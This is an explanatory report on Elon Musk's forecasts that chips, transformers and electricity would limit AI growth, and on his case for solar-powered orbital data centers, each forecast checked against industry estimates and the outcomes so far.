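# Elon Musk's forecasts of AI bottlenecks in chips, electricity and orbital computing

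## What Musk predicted about chips, transformers and electricity

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and he founded the AI company xAI. Since early 2024 he has publicly forecast whether AI's next bottleneck would be the specialized chips that train and run AI models, the equipment that feeds electricity to those chips, or the electricity itself. By 2026 he was arguing that power supply on Earth cannot grow fast enough for AI, and that the computing will have to move to solar-powered satellites. Most of these forecasts came with dates.

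The earliest of these forecasts dates from early 2024, when Musk took questions remotely at Bosch Connected World, an industry conference held by the German engineering company Bosch. The technology site New Atlas printed his answers, lightly edited, in its article *Elon Musk*. Musk called the constraints on AI computing "very predictable". He said that chips had been in short supply a year earlier and that the next shortage would be of voltage transformers, which step grid voltage down to a level equipment can use. He expected electricity to run short after that, so that in 2025 companies would have more chips than they could find power for.

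He tied this to growth in the AI computing power coming online, which he said "appears to be increasing by a factor of 10 every six months" (a hundredfold a year). He added that this obviously could not go on forever, or it would exceed the mass of the universe. He also mentioned electric cars, which need both electricity and voltage transformers and so compete with AI for the same equipment.

On April 8, 2024, he gave a slightly looser version to Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. As Chen reported in *Elon Musk says electricity is key constraint for AI development*, Musk said chips had been the main constraint so far and electricity would become crucial in the next year or two, which extends the deadline to 2026. He said a shortage of advanced chips was slowing the training of Grok 2, xAI's next language model, which needed about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and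 that Grok 3 would need 100,000.

### From the power plant to the chip

A wire loses energy as heat in proportion to the square of the current it carries. For a given amount of power, ten times the voltage means a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss, so utilities send electricity over long distances at very high voltage. A step-up voltage transformer near the power plant raises the voltage, and step-down transformers at the other end lower it. At the Bosch conference, Musk said the voltage goes from 100 to 300 kilovolts at the utility to six volts at the end. That is a reduction of between 17,000 and 50,000 times. The voltage drops in stages, and the last stages are in power supplies close to the chips.

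Voltage transformers were already hard to get when Musk spoke. Sloan (2024) reported in *Electrical transformers could be a giant bottleneck waiting for the AI industry* that buyers waited up to four years for new units, and that prices were about 70% higher than in January 2020. American factories could supply only about a fifth of domestic demand. Their owners had expanded before the 2008 housing crash, lost heavily, and were reluctant to expand again. Utilities and insurers also tend to require a full backup set for critical projects, which increases demand.

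Besides voltage transformers, a data center needs switchgear (industrial-scale circuit breakers), wiring, backup power and a lot of cooling, because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. The same data center can therefore have several power figures, usually given in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. IT power covers only what the chips, storage and networking draw. Total facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. The generating capacity behind the site must be larger still, because generators break down and need servicing. The research firm SemiAnalysis equated 10 GW of IT power with 7.3 million H100s, or about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment.

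Musk's forecasts are about which of these inputs is the binding constraint, meaning the one whose shortage sets how fast AI computing can grow at a given time. Leaving everything but chips and power aside, the relation is simple:

running chips = the smaller of (chips delivered) and (power connected ÷ power needed per chip)

A company with 100,000 chips but enough electricity for 60,000 can run only 60,000. Buying more chips wouldn't help, and buying more electricity would help only until all 100,000 were running. A forecast that electricity will be the next shortage therefore means that there will be more chips than there is electricity to run them. This could happen without the total electricity supply shrinking or homes losing power.

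### Why supply would not catch up

Musk gave the fullest account of his reasoning in February 2026, in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a cofounder of the payments company Stripe, on Collison's show Cheeky Pint. Patel began by asking why anyone should go to great lengths over energy when it makes up only 10 to 15% of a data center's total cost of ownership (everything it costs over its life, chips included). Musk replied that the issue was availability. A company that has already paid for its chips can afford expensive electricity, but it can't run them if nobody can deliver that electricity.

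Musk's central claim was that chip output "is growing pretty much exponentially" while electrical output outside China is more or less flat. Fortune reported that he had called China's growth in electricity "tremendous" at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He put average American consumption at half a terawatt. By that figure, a terawatt of AI data centers would use twice as much electricity as the United States does now.

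High demand would normally correct such a mismatch by giving people a reason to build power plants. In much of the interview, Patel and Collison propose ways this could happen and Musk explains what would get in the way.

Musk said that connecting to the grid is slow because utilities move at the pace of the public commissions that regulate them. A company that asks for a large connection waits a year for the utility to finish its study. Collison suggested on-site generation, which means building private power plants next to the data centers. xAI had done this for Colossus 2, its data center in the Memphis area, but Musk described it as difficult, citing the "number of miracles in series" it took to get a gigawatt running. The team connected a set of gas turbines, ran into permit trouble in Tennessee, built the plant across the state line in Mississippi and ran high-power lines a few miles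 back to the data center.

Anyone who wants to copy xAI has to find turbines, and Musk said manufacturers had sold out through 2030. He blamed the backlog on the blades, which spin, and the vanes, which stay fixed and direct hot gas onto the blades. Both have to survive extreme heat and require a very specialized casting process. By his account, only three companies in the world do this casting, and a buyer can get every other part of a turbine 12 to 18 months before the blades and vanes arrive. Patel objected that turbine companies already exist and can make more turbines, and asked why that should be harder than the unsolved engineering of data centers in space. Musk essentially answered "try doing it and then you'll see", and guessed that SpaceX and Tesla would have to cast the parts themselves. SpaceX has since started investing in gas turbines, according to *马斯克警告：相当严重的电力危机！* (2026),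 from the Chinese finance portal 东方财富网 (Eastmoney).

The other option was solar power. Patel calculated that a terawatt of continuous supply would take about four terawatts of panels, because panels on the ground average roughly a quarter of their rated output, and that these would cover about 1% of American land. Musk did not dispute the area, but he cited permits, import tariffs of "several hundred percent" and the tiny size of American panel production as obstacles. He was still more open to solar than to gas. He called scaling up solar on the ground "a good way to go" for anyone with time to find land, get permits and add batteries, and said that both Tesla and SpaceX were working toward making 100 GW of solar cells a year.

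Musk's forecast of a power shortage covers large computing clusters, which need electricity in one place and around the clock. He exempted cars and robots that carry their own AI chips, because they are spread across the whole grid and can charge at night, when demand drops. American power plants can produce over 1,000 GW at peak but average only 500 GW because of that drop.

### How much power one chip needs

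Musk also argued that most people underestimate how much electricity AI chips need. He said newcomers multiply the power consumption of a GB300, a recent Nvidia model, by the number of chips and think they have the answer. He estimated that every 110,000 GB300s need roughly 300 megawatts of generation, or about 2.7 kilowatts per chip.

He built the figure up in steps. To the chip itself he added networking, ordinary processors and storage. Then came cooling, sized for the worst hour of the worst day of the year, which in Memphis adds 40%. On top of that he put another 20 to 25%, because some of the generators will always be out of service for maintenance. The two percentages multiply:

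1.4 × 1.2 = 1.68, and 1.4 × 1.25 = 1.75

Dividing 2.7 kilowatts by these factors gives about 1.6 kilowatts of IT power per chip. The other 1.1 kilowatts, around 40% of the total, is generating capacity for cooling and reserve. Musk also gave a rounder figure of one gigawatt for 330,000 chips, or about 3 kilowatts each. At 2.7 kilowatts each, they would need about 900 megawatts.

The research group Epoch AI uses a larger multiplier, putting a facility's total power at about 2.5 times that of its chips. This doesn't conflict with Musk's figure, because Epoch AI's multiplier also covers networking and other computing equipment, which Musk had already counted before he applied his percentages.

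### From 2025 to 2027

In the February 2026 interview, Musk still placed the shortage in the future, but now dated it to the end of that year. He expected chip production to outpace the ability to turn chips on, at least for large clusters. "The chips are going to be piling up", he said, though he called this a guess. He expected chips to become the limit again once computing can move to orbit, because a new chip factory takes about five years to reach volume production. Memory chips worried him most.

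On August 29, 2026, Musk posted on X that, by a "consensus estimate", about 15 GW of the AI computing hardware produced in 2027 could not be turned on that year. In the post, which 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026), he added that the problem was harder than finding power because builders also need voltage transformers, wiring, liquid cooling, massive chillers and complex networking. He had already predicted a shortage of voltage transformers in 2024.

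Three days later he addressed a meeting of the G20, the group of large economies, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. He said analysts expected "at least a 15 gigawatt shortfall of power in 2027 for AI chips", according to IANS's *Musk warns G20 of looming AI power crunch* (2026). This was a stronger claim than the one in the post, which gave the figure as "about" 15 and described hardware that would sit idle for several reasons, not only a shortage of power. The power crisis had already begun, according to a summary of the address that Musk shared afterwards and 24/7 Wall St. carried in *Musk warns G20 of a 15 gigawatt AI power shortfall by 2027* (2026).

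Musk had also changed his growth rates. He now had AI chip production rising 40 to 50% a year and available power outside China rising 10 to 20%, whereas in February he had called electrical output there nearly flat. On the new figures, chip production would grow 17 to 36% a year relative to available power. He told the meeting that whatever grows faster "will eventually overwhelm the slower rising thing". That follows, but predicting when also requires the levels of supply and demand, and so depends on the 15 GW estimate.

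Musk told the governments present that they could attract AI companies by building a lot of power and offering it to them. As a commercial example, he said Google and Anthropic were renting computing from SpaceX because it had built its own power plants, 董静 (Dong Jing) reported in *G20峰会上，科技大佬盯上AI基建“电力”和“人力”瓶颈！*. At the same meeting, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, pointed instead to a shortage of skilled workers to build the data centers.

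Where does the 15 GW come from? Musk named no analyst in the post, and none in the remarks that IANS quoted. The most detailed breakdown of the estimate comes from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), in *马斯克：2027年生产的AI算力，或许无法在2027年真正通电上线*, which does not identify its author either:

| 2027 | AI chips (GW) | New data center capacity able to run them (GW) | Midpoint of that capacity (GW) |
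|---|---|---|---|
| World | 45–50 | 28–40 | about 33 |
| North America | 33–35 | 17–23 | about 20 |

Subtracting the world midpoint from chip production leaves a gap of 12 to 17 GW, or "about 15", which is roughly a third of the year's chips. The same calculation for North America leaves 13 to 15 GW, so nearly the whole gap is there. But the ranges are wide, and their extremes would allow a gap anywhere from 5 to 22 GW. 华尔街见闻 also stressed that the problem in the United States would be getting power to finished data centers in time, rather than a lack of generation, because of queues for grid connections, slow permits, and late deliveries of voltage transformers, switchgear and gas turbines.

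The North American capacity figures are for IT power. If the 15 GW figure is also for IT power, powering those chips would take 25 or 26 GW of generation by Musk's multipliers. For comparison, Epoch AI puts peak demand at 19 GW in the Netherlands and about 31 GW in New York State.

"Consensus" probably overstates how much forecasters agreed on this estimate. SemiAnalysis forecast that the world would add 43 GW of data centers in 2027, while the investor Brad Gerstner expected about 25 GW. In October 2026, *Datacenters 2027* (Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros, Reyk Knuhtsen and Dylan Patel, 2026) defended the SemiAnalysis forecast against Gerstner's. If those figures measure the same thing as the table, adding 43 GW would leave only 2 to 7 GW of the year's chips without power, and adding 25 GW would leave 20 to 25 GW without it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also raised the possibility that the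 shortage could move to chips.

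## Whether the shortages came as predicted

Musk's 2024 forecasts can now be checked, though the 15 GW estimate can't be until 2027 is over. He expected a shortage of voltage transformers after chips, then one of electricity in 2025, or by 2026 in the looser version he gave Tangen. Whether this happened depends on how strongly his claim is read. The weak reading is that power and electrical equipment would delay many projects and leave some chips idle, while the strong reading is that power would replace chips as the limit on how fast AI computing as a whole can grow.

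The weak reading can be true while the strong one is false, because chips and power have to be in the same place. Suppose one company has 100,000 chips and electricity for 60,000, and another has 60,000 chips and electricity for 100,000. Together they have enough electricity for all 160,000 chips, but can run only 120,000, because the first company is short of power and the second is short of chips. So an executive's report of idle chips is good evidence for the weak reading but poor evidence for the strong one. If the strong reading were true, chips should be getting easier to buy, because customers who couldn't power them would eventually stop ordering.

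### Chips stayed scarce

Musk based his 2024 forecast on computing power growing tenfold every six months, or doubling about every 55 days. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled only about every nine months since 2024.

These figures measure different things. Musk was talking about computing power coming online, which takes finished data centers as well as chips, while Juniewicz and You counted chips at the point of sale. But nobody can switch on chips that don't exist, so computing power can't come online a hundred times faster each year for long while sales grow 2.5-fold. Other ways of measuring the growth don't rescue his number either:

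| What is growing | Growth per year | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power coming online, early 2024 | 100× | Musk |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, 2023 | about 6× | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | about 2.5× | Epoch AI |
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | about 3.3× | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of the largest single data center, since August 2024 | about 3.3× | Epoch AI |

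According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. If the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the electricity those chips need therefore grows about 1.8-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4). That is still far faster than American power supply has grown, but it gives utilities and turbine makers years to respond, rather than the weeks they would have had at Musk's original rate.

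Chips also remained hard to get. An AI chip combines a processor, which the industry calls advanced logic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of both this packaging and this memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. A company that needs more logic can outbid phone makers for it, but there were few other buyers to outbid for packaging and memory.

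Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the main bottleneck, partly because newer chips carry much more of it: Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200. By May 2026 all three major memory suppliers had effectively sold out, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027 and advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck too.

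In 2025, the year in which Musk expected more chips than anyone could power, chipmakers ran short of packaging and then of memory. In SpaceX's (2026) transcript of its August 4 call with investors, Musk said that the "limiting factor currently is memory", with output rising around 20% a year and demand rising 200%. By his own account, then, power was not yet the main constraint. His post about 15 GW of idle hardware, less than four weeks later, doesn't contradict this, because it was about 2027.

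The strong reading could still be right if many of the chips sold are sitting unused in warehouses. Companies that fear losing their place in the queue might keep ordering chips they can't use, and sales figures would not show this. The 99 AI sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overhead, while its estimate of AI capacity worldwide was already about 30 GW at the end of 2025. But the survey leaves out many smaller sites, so the difference is weak evidence of idle chips. Stockpiling on a scale that mattered would also have to continue for a long time, at enormous cost, without buyers cutting their orders. Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

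### Voltage transformers stayed scarce too

Musk's forecast of a voltage transformer shortage was already partly true when he made it, because buyers faced waits of up to four years. There were reasons to expect the shortage to last. Sloan reported that the prices of copper and of the special steel used in transformers had doubled since 2020, and that only one American company made that steel. Benjamin Boucher, an analyst at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, expected the shortage to get worse without considerable new investment.

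The transformer shortage did last. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* describes waits for large voltage transformers that have grown from months to years, and even tighter markets for gas turbines and the piston engines that can replace them. Musk still listed voltage transformers as an obstacle in August 2026. This evidence includes no current price or waiting time to compare with the figures from early 2024, so it is unclear whether the shortage has eased or worsened. It was probably never the main limit on AI computing as a whole, since chip packaging and memory were selling out over the same period.

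### Idle chips and crowded grids

The best-known case of chips without power is Microsoft. In late 2025, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast co-hosted by Brad Gerstner that the company's problem was now a shortage of "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready, rather than of chips. He said chips could end up in inventory because there was nowhere to plug them in. Musk had predicted almost exactly this for 2025, and Microsoft is one of the world's largest chip buyers. However, Nadella was describing a shortage of buildings as well as electricity, and a building can be late for reasons other than power.

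Some finished data centers have also gone without power. In November 2025, Bloomberg reported that two new data centers in Santa Clara, California, stood empty while the city's utility worked to expand its power network.

Works in Progress, a magazine about economics and technology, reports that PJM, the largest American grid, could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet projected demand. ERCOT, which provides 90% of Texas's electricity, forecasts that it will fall short in summer 2028. Both are warnings about later years, so they support Musk's 2027 forecast better than his 2025 one.

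The United States is also due to add a record 86 GW of generating capacity in 2026, according to US Energy Information Administration figures cited in Live in the Future's *America Is Adding 86 Gigawatts of Power This Year* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the idea that American power supply is stagnant, but the total overstates how much dependable power the grid will gain. Live in the Future calculated that only 7 GW of it can run at night, while data centers need another 14.5 GW of round-the-clock supply every year. The 7 GW figure seems too pessimistic, since the planned capacity includes batteries and wind farms, which can both deliver power after dark. Still, data centers can't count on anything close to the full 86 GW.

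How close is the strong reading to coming true? In June 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues wrote in *US Grid Constraints* that the grid was still serving most American data centers but had reached a tipping point. They forecast that by 2028 over half of the data centers built each year would rely on power generated on site. In October, Goldman Sachs warned that the grid was becoming AI's biggest bottleneck, according to Mills (2026) in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*.

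Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, cites a projection that American AI data centers will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW by 2030. Another tenfold increase would bring them to 500 GW by 2035, which would take more electricity than all American customers buy today. Horton, who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, uses this extrapolation to argue that AI companies should invest in energy now. It doesn't show that power was the limit in 2025 or 2026.

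### Whether money can solve the problem

In December 2025 Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in the essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. In an earlier report for Google DeepMind on the growth of AI to 2030, Epoch AI also judged that the possible bottlenecks, including power, could probably be overcome.

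Cost estimates support this view. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion for 946 megawatts of IT power, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost $876 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling the electricity price would add the same amount each year, about 2% of the cost of building a gigawatt.

Waiting for power costs far more than paying extra for electricity. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, told investors in August that new computing capacity was paying for itself in less than a year. At $38 billion per gigawatt, each gigawatt would bring in more than $100 million a day. If paying twice as much for electricity gets a gigawatt running nine days sooner, the added income covers the first year's extra cost. Prices for rented computing may fall, but only a very large drop would change this conclusion.

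Patel made a similar point about cost in the February interview, and Musk answered that the issue was availability. The disagreement is therefore about whether money can buy power quickly, and lately it has. When SemiAnalysis first surveyed on-site generation, every major AI cluster except Musk's ran on grid power. OpenAI has since built a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with no grid connection. According to SemiAnalysis, it has 1.4 GW of IT power and more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each. The engines can generate at least 2.1 GW, or 1.5 times the IT power, which is a little less than Musk's rule of thumb would require. They are piston engines, so they don't need the turbine blades that Musk described as the worst bottleneck.

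A rich company that outbids others for engines doesn't increase the supply. Solving a shared shortage requires more production, which takes time even when money is available. The National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank, concluded that the United States is technically capable of building the gas wells, pipelines and power plants that AI needs, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. Musk also describes permits and utilities as obstacles, but he doesn't expect them to change fast enough.

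For 2025 and most of 2026, the evidence fits Epoch AI's view better than the strong reading. Power shortages delayed projects, led companies to build their own power plants and left some of Microsoft's chips unused, but they did not create a general surplus of chips.

### Musk's own data centers

Colossus 2 is probably the best example of a company paying to get around the limits of the grid. xAI, now part of SpaceX, began clearing land for the site in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reconstructs the site's growth from satellite images and company filings. By October 2025 the site had its first 110,000 chips and 239 megawatts of IT power. It reached 490 megawatts in April 2026 and 946 in June, sixteen months after clearing began, and remained at that level in September.

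Epoch AI thinks xAI may have put the gas turbines in Mississippi to get faster approval, which fits Musk's account of permit trouble in Tennessee. Batteries next to the data center can cover sudden jumps in demand. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, with satellite images from May 2026, lists about 1.3 GW of generation at Colossus 2 and no grid power. Colossus 1, the older site nearby, has a 300 MW grid supply.

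By Musk's multipliers, 946 megawatts of IT power needs about 1,600 megawatts of generation. Either xAI added turbines after May or it runs with a smaller reserve than Musk recommends. Either way, chips and power arrived at about the same time. Epoch AI calculated that in June the site had enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough generation for about 900, while its chip servers drew at least 830.

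In early November Colossus 2 was the second-largest AI data center, behind a 1,037-megawatt Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). On November 27 Epoch AI ranked it first, at 1,246 megawatts. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In December Musk said that Colossus 2 would double in about a month. If he meant power, it would reach about 2,500 megawatts. Epoch AI had projected in August that it would reach only 1,500 megawatts in February 2027.

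SpaceX reported 1.4 GW of computing capacity across all its sites at the end of June 2026, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier, and expects over 2 GW by the end of the year. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 0.34 GW, so the two Colossus sites had about 1.6 GW in late November. SpaceX may count slightly more generously, since its June figure was about 0.1 GW above Epoch AI's estimates for the same two sites. SpaceX could still meet its target, but it would need to add another 0.3 to 0.4 GW in about a month.

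The target for the end of 2027 is much harder. Musk told investors to expect closer to 10 GW than 5. He is aiming for 20 GW of power and cooling by then and expects to get about 15, because some projects will be late. He wants "far more power, cooling and electrical equipment than we have GPUs" (AI chips), since the chips are the expensive part. This plan is sensible if, as he believes, power is cheap but slow to add. By his own multipliers, though, 10 GW of IT power needs about 17 GW of generation, so 15 GW would fall about 2 GW short.

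Judging by its reported and expected spending, SpaceX may well run out of money for chips before it runs out of power. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX made $19.6 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, with more than $16.4 billion going to AI. At Colossus 2's cost per gigawatt, $16.4 billion buys a little over 0.4 GW. Growing from 2 GW to 7.5 GW, the minimum needed to be closer to 10 GW than 5 GW, would cost about $210 billion, and reaching 10 GW would cost about $300 billion. Gerut also reported that analysts expect SpaceX's capital spending to be about $70 billion in 2026 and $197 billion in 2028. Cheaper hardware or leased equipment could narrow the gap.

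The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows tenfold every six months | None given (2024) | Wrong: sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 |
| Voltage transformers are the next shortage after chips | None given (2024) | Shortage real, but already under way; packaging and memory also ran short |
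| More chips than electricity to run them | 2025, later 2026 | True of some companies, including Microsoft; no sign of it across the industry |
| Chips pile up at large clusters | End of 2026 | Not yet due; Musk still named memory as the limit in August |
| SpaceX has over 2 GW | End of 2026 | Not yet due; about 1.6 GW at the two Colossus sites in late November |
| Colossus 2 doubles | About January 2027 | Not yet due |
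| About 15 GW of the year's AI hardware sits idle | 2027 | Not yet due |
| SpaceX has closer to 10 GW than 5 | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

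## Musk's case for data centers in orbit

Musk expects most of the world's AI to move before long from data centers like Colossus 2 to orbital data centers, which are satellites that run AI chips on solar power and send the results down to Earth. In the February 2026 interview on Cheeky Pint, he argued that orbit would be both the cheapest place to run AI and the only place where it could keep growing. The second claim matters more to his argument, and the two need separate evidence.

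### Sunlight, heat and permits

According to Musk, a solar panel produces about five times as much electricity in space as on the ground, because space has no night, seasons, clouds or air. This is about right. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers roughly 1,360 watts per square meter, while manufacturers rate their panels at 1,000. A panel in constant sunlight therefore produces 1.36 times its rated output. Dividing that by Patel's 25% average for panels on the ground gives:

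1.36 ÷ 0.25 = 5.4

At a sunny desert site where panels average 30%, the advantage falls to about 4.5.

Constant sunlight depends on the orbit, though. Most satellites a few hundred kilometers up spend around a third of their time in Earth's shadow, so they need batteries. A satellite can avoid nearly all of the shadow by following the line between day and night, in a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit. Musk saw "some value" in sun-synchronous orbits but said a satellite also starts to get out of the shadow if it flies high enough.

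Musk also expects solar panels for space to be cheaper to make, since they need little glass and no heavy frame to survive the weather. Large radiator panels give off the chips' heat as infrared light, so satellites don't need the chillers that add so much to power demand in Memphis. They also don't need land, a local permit or a place in the queue for a grid connection. When Patel suggested that this made space "really a regulatory play", Musk answered that it is harder to scale on the ground than in space.

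Patel also asked how anyone would repair chips in orbit, since they often fail during training. Musk said most failures come early in a chip's life, so SpaceX can run the chips on the ground first and launch the ones that survive. He also expects most AI computing to be inference, which means running models that are already trained. Inference suits satellites better than training because a small group of chips can answer a request without constantly exchanging data with thousands of others.

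### Cost or scale

Savings on solar power alone would not justify moving data centers to orbit. Musk put the price of Chinese solar cells at 25 to 30 cents per watt. A gigawatt of constant power in orbit would take about 0.74 GW of these cells, costing around $0.2 billion. He said solar power in space is ten times cheaper than on the ground once batteries are included, which implies about $2 billion for the same gigawatt on Earth. The $1.8 billion saving is only about 5% of the $38 billion cost per gigawatt implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2.

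That $1.8 billion saving also has to pay for the launch. If a ton of satellite carries 100 kilowatts of computing, as Musk assumes, satellites carrying a gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tons. Launch costs would have to fall below $180 per kilogram for the energy savings to cover them, and that doesn't count the cost of any part of the satellite except its solar cells.

The case for orbit depends on Musk's answer to Patel that the problem with energy is availability rather than cost. Later in the interview he said, "The point is you won't be able to scale on the ground." If he is right, the alternative to putting a chip in orbit is leaving it in a warehouse, where it earns nothing, so a company could pay a lot for launches and still be better off.

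When Patel asked whether he meant terawatts of computing, Musk said yes. A terawatt is over 30 times the AI capacity that Epoch AI estimated for the whole world at the end of 2025. The argument for orbit is strongest at that scale, because finding that much power on Earth would be very hard. Musk forecasts that orbit will be the cheapest option within two or three years, but the argument is weaker over that period because companies with enough money have so far managed to buy engines and turbines.

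Musk's longest-range argument is that Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy, so a civilization that wants much more than that has to collect it in space. He estimated that a millionth of the Sun's output would be roughly 100,000 times the electricity the world now generates. The true figure is about 100 million times, so he understated his case by a factor of a thousand. The argument has little bearing on where to put a data center in 2029, since AI on Earth uses energy equal to a tiny share of the sunlight that already arrives.

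### The dated forecasts

At Davos in January 2026, Musk said orbit would be the cheapest place for AI within two to three years, his first dated forecast of the year. In the interview, published on February 5, he said it would take 36 months or less, and "probably closer to 30 months". When Collison asked about five years ahead, Musk predicted that SpaceX would by then launch more AI computing each year than the total running on Earth. He put the launches at "a few hundred gigawatts per year" and rising.

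| Made in | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Orbit is the cheapest place to run AI | January 2028 to January 2029 |
| February 2026 | The same | August 2028 to February 2029 |
| February 2026 | About a million tons a year to orbit | 2029 or 2030 |
| February 2026 | A few hundred gigawatts of AI launched each year, more than the total on Earth | Early 2031 |
| August 2026 | Launches of AI satellites begin | 2027 |
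| August 2026 | Starship flies at least once a day | About August 2027 |

### A million tons a year

The forecasts for 2029 and later depend on a short calculation that Musk has called the "basic math":

1,000,000 tons a year × 100 kilowatts per ton = 100 GW a year

This statement probably comes from SpaceX's February 2026 announcement of its merger with xAI, and Musk used the same figures in the interview that month. At least one account dates the statement to October 2025.

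Musk's plan relies on Starship, which SpaceX is designing so that both stages can land and fly again. Launching a million tons a year would take 5,000 flights at 200 tons each, or 10,000 at 100 tons each, which is slightly more than one an hour. Patel remarked on how extraordinary that rate would be. Musk replied that airlines manage a higher one, and that SpaceX was preparing for 10,000 launches a year and maybe 20,000 or 30,000. The larger numbers match his 2031 forecast of 300 GW, since that much capacity would weigh three million tons and take 15,000 to 30,000 flights.

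He thought that as few as 20 or 30 ships could handle 10,000 launches a year if each flew again after about 30 hours. Thirty ships at that pace would make about 8,800 flights a year, so his estimate is slightly low but reasonable. It depends on each ship being able to return from orbit and launch again the next day, hundreds of times a year.

On the August 2026 investor call, Musk said SpaceX was delivering about 2,500 tons a year with its smaller Falcon rockets, against about 300 tons for the rest of the world. A million tons is 400 times the Falcon total. At 100 kilowatts per ton, a full year of Falcon launches could carry only a quarter of a gigawatt of capacity, about a fifth of what Colossus 2 had in late November.

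The calculation also depends on the figure of 100 kilowatts per ton, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. If the satellites turn out twice as heavy, SpaceX needs twice as many flights for the same computing.

### Chips again, and then the Moon

Musk's own figures support his view that if the launches work, chips, and memory above all, would become the bottleneck again. If production grows 40 to 50% a year from the 45 to 50 GW expected for 2027, the whole industry will make enough chips for about 170 to 250 GW in 2031, which is less than the 300 GW to be launched that year.

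His answer is a chip factory called Terafab, which he has said would make memory as well as processors. In the interview he ruled out relying on existing chipmakers because they produce too few chips. He planned to buy standard chipmaking machines from the few companies that make them, such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, use them unconventionally, and later modify them to work faster.

SpaceX said on its October 20 earnings call that Terafab would produce chips in volume in 2028, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That date is hard to reconcile with the five years that Musk allowed in February for a new chip factory. If Terafab takes that long, its chips will come too late for most of his orbital forecasts.

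Musk thinks rocket fuel will be the next limit, once launches from Earth reach about a terawatt of computing a year. At 100 kilowatts per ton, that is ten million tons a year, the rate he told investors in August that Starship would probably reach eventually. It would require a launch every five to ten minutes.

To go beyond a terawatt, Musk wants to launch from the Moon with a mass driver, a long electric track that accelerates cargo to escape speed. The Moon has a sixth of Earth's gravity and no air to slow the cargo, so no rocket is needed. He estimated that this could reach a petawatt (a thousand terawatts) a year. On the August call he added that robots would build factories on the Moon to make solar panels and radiators. He conceded that the plan "sounds totally nuts" and said only that it would happen sooner than people think.

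### The license and the first satellite

SpaceX has a license for the satellites but has not launched any. It applied on January 30, 2026 to operate up to a million of them, according to a notice from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026), which licenses American satellites because they use radio. In its application, SpaceX described the system as a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can use the full power of its star. In June it named the constellation Starmind, Wall (2026) reported in *Another 'Star' is born*.

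The FCC approved the application on November 25. The satellites will normally communicate by laser, but the license lets SpaceX use radio as a backup, according to *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026). Google and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, also plan to put computing in orbit, and David noted that the FCC was still reviewing other proposals.

The approval is weak evidence that SpaceX can do what Musk has forecast. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, reported that the FCC declined to judge whether orbital data centers make commercial sense. SpaceX has to launch only one satellite by November 2033 to meet the first deadline, and it did not have to post a bond. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding space debris only below 600 kilometers, but SpaceX wants to put nearly all the satellites between 600 and 1,002 kilometers. Canales used to work at Viasat, a satellite company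 that opposed the application, but anyone can check these terms in the license.

SpaceX's schedule is much faster than the FCC's. Musk told investors in August that Starmind was not "some sort of far-future, distant thing" and that launches would start in 2027. The first model, AI1, is due late that year, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* (2026). On the October call, SpaceX still gave 2027 as the start date for its new constellations.

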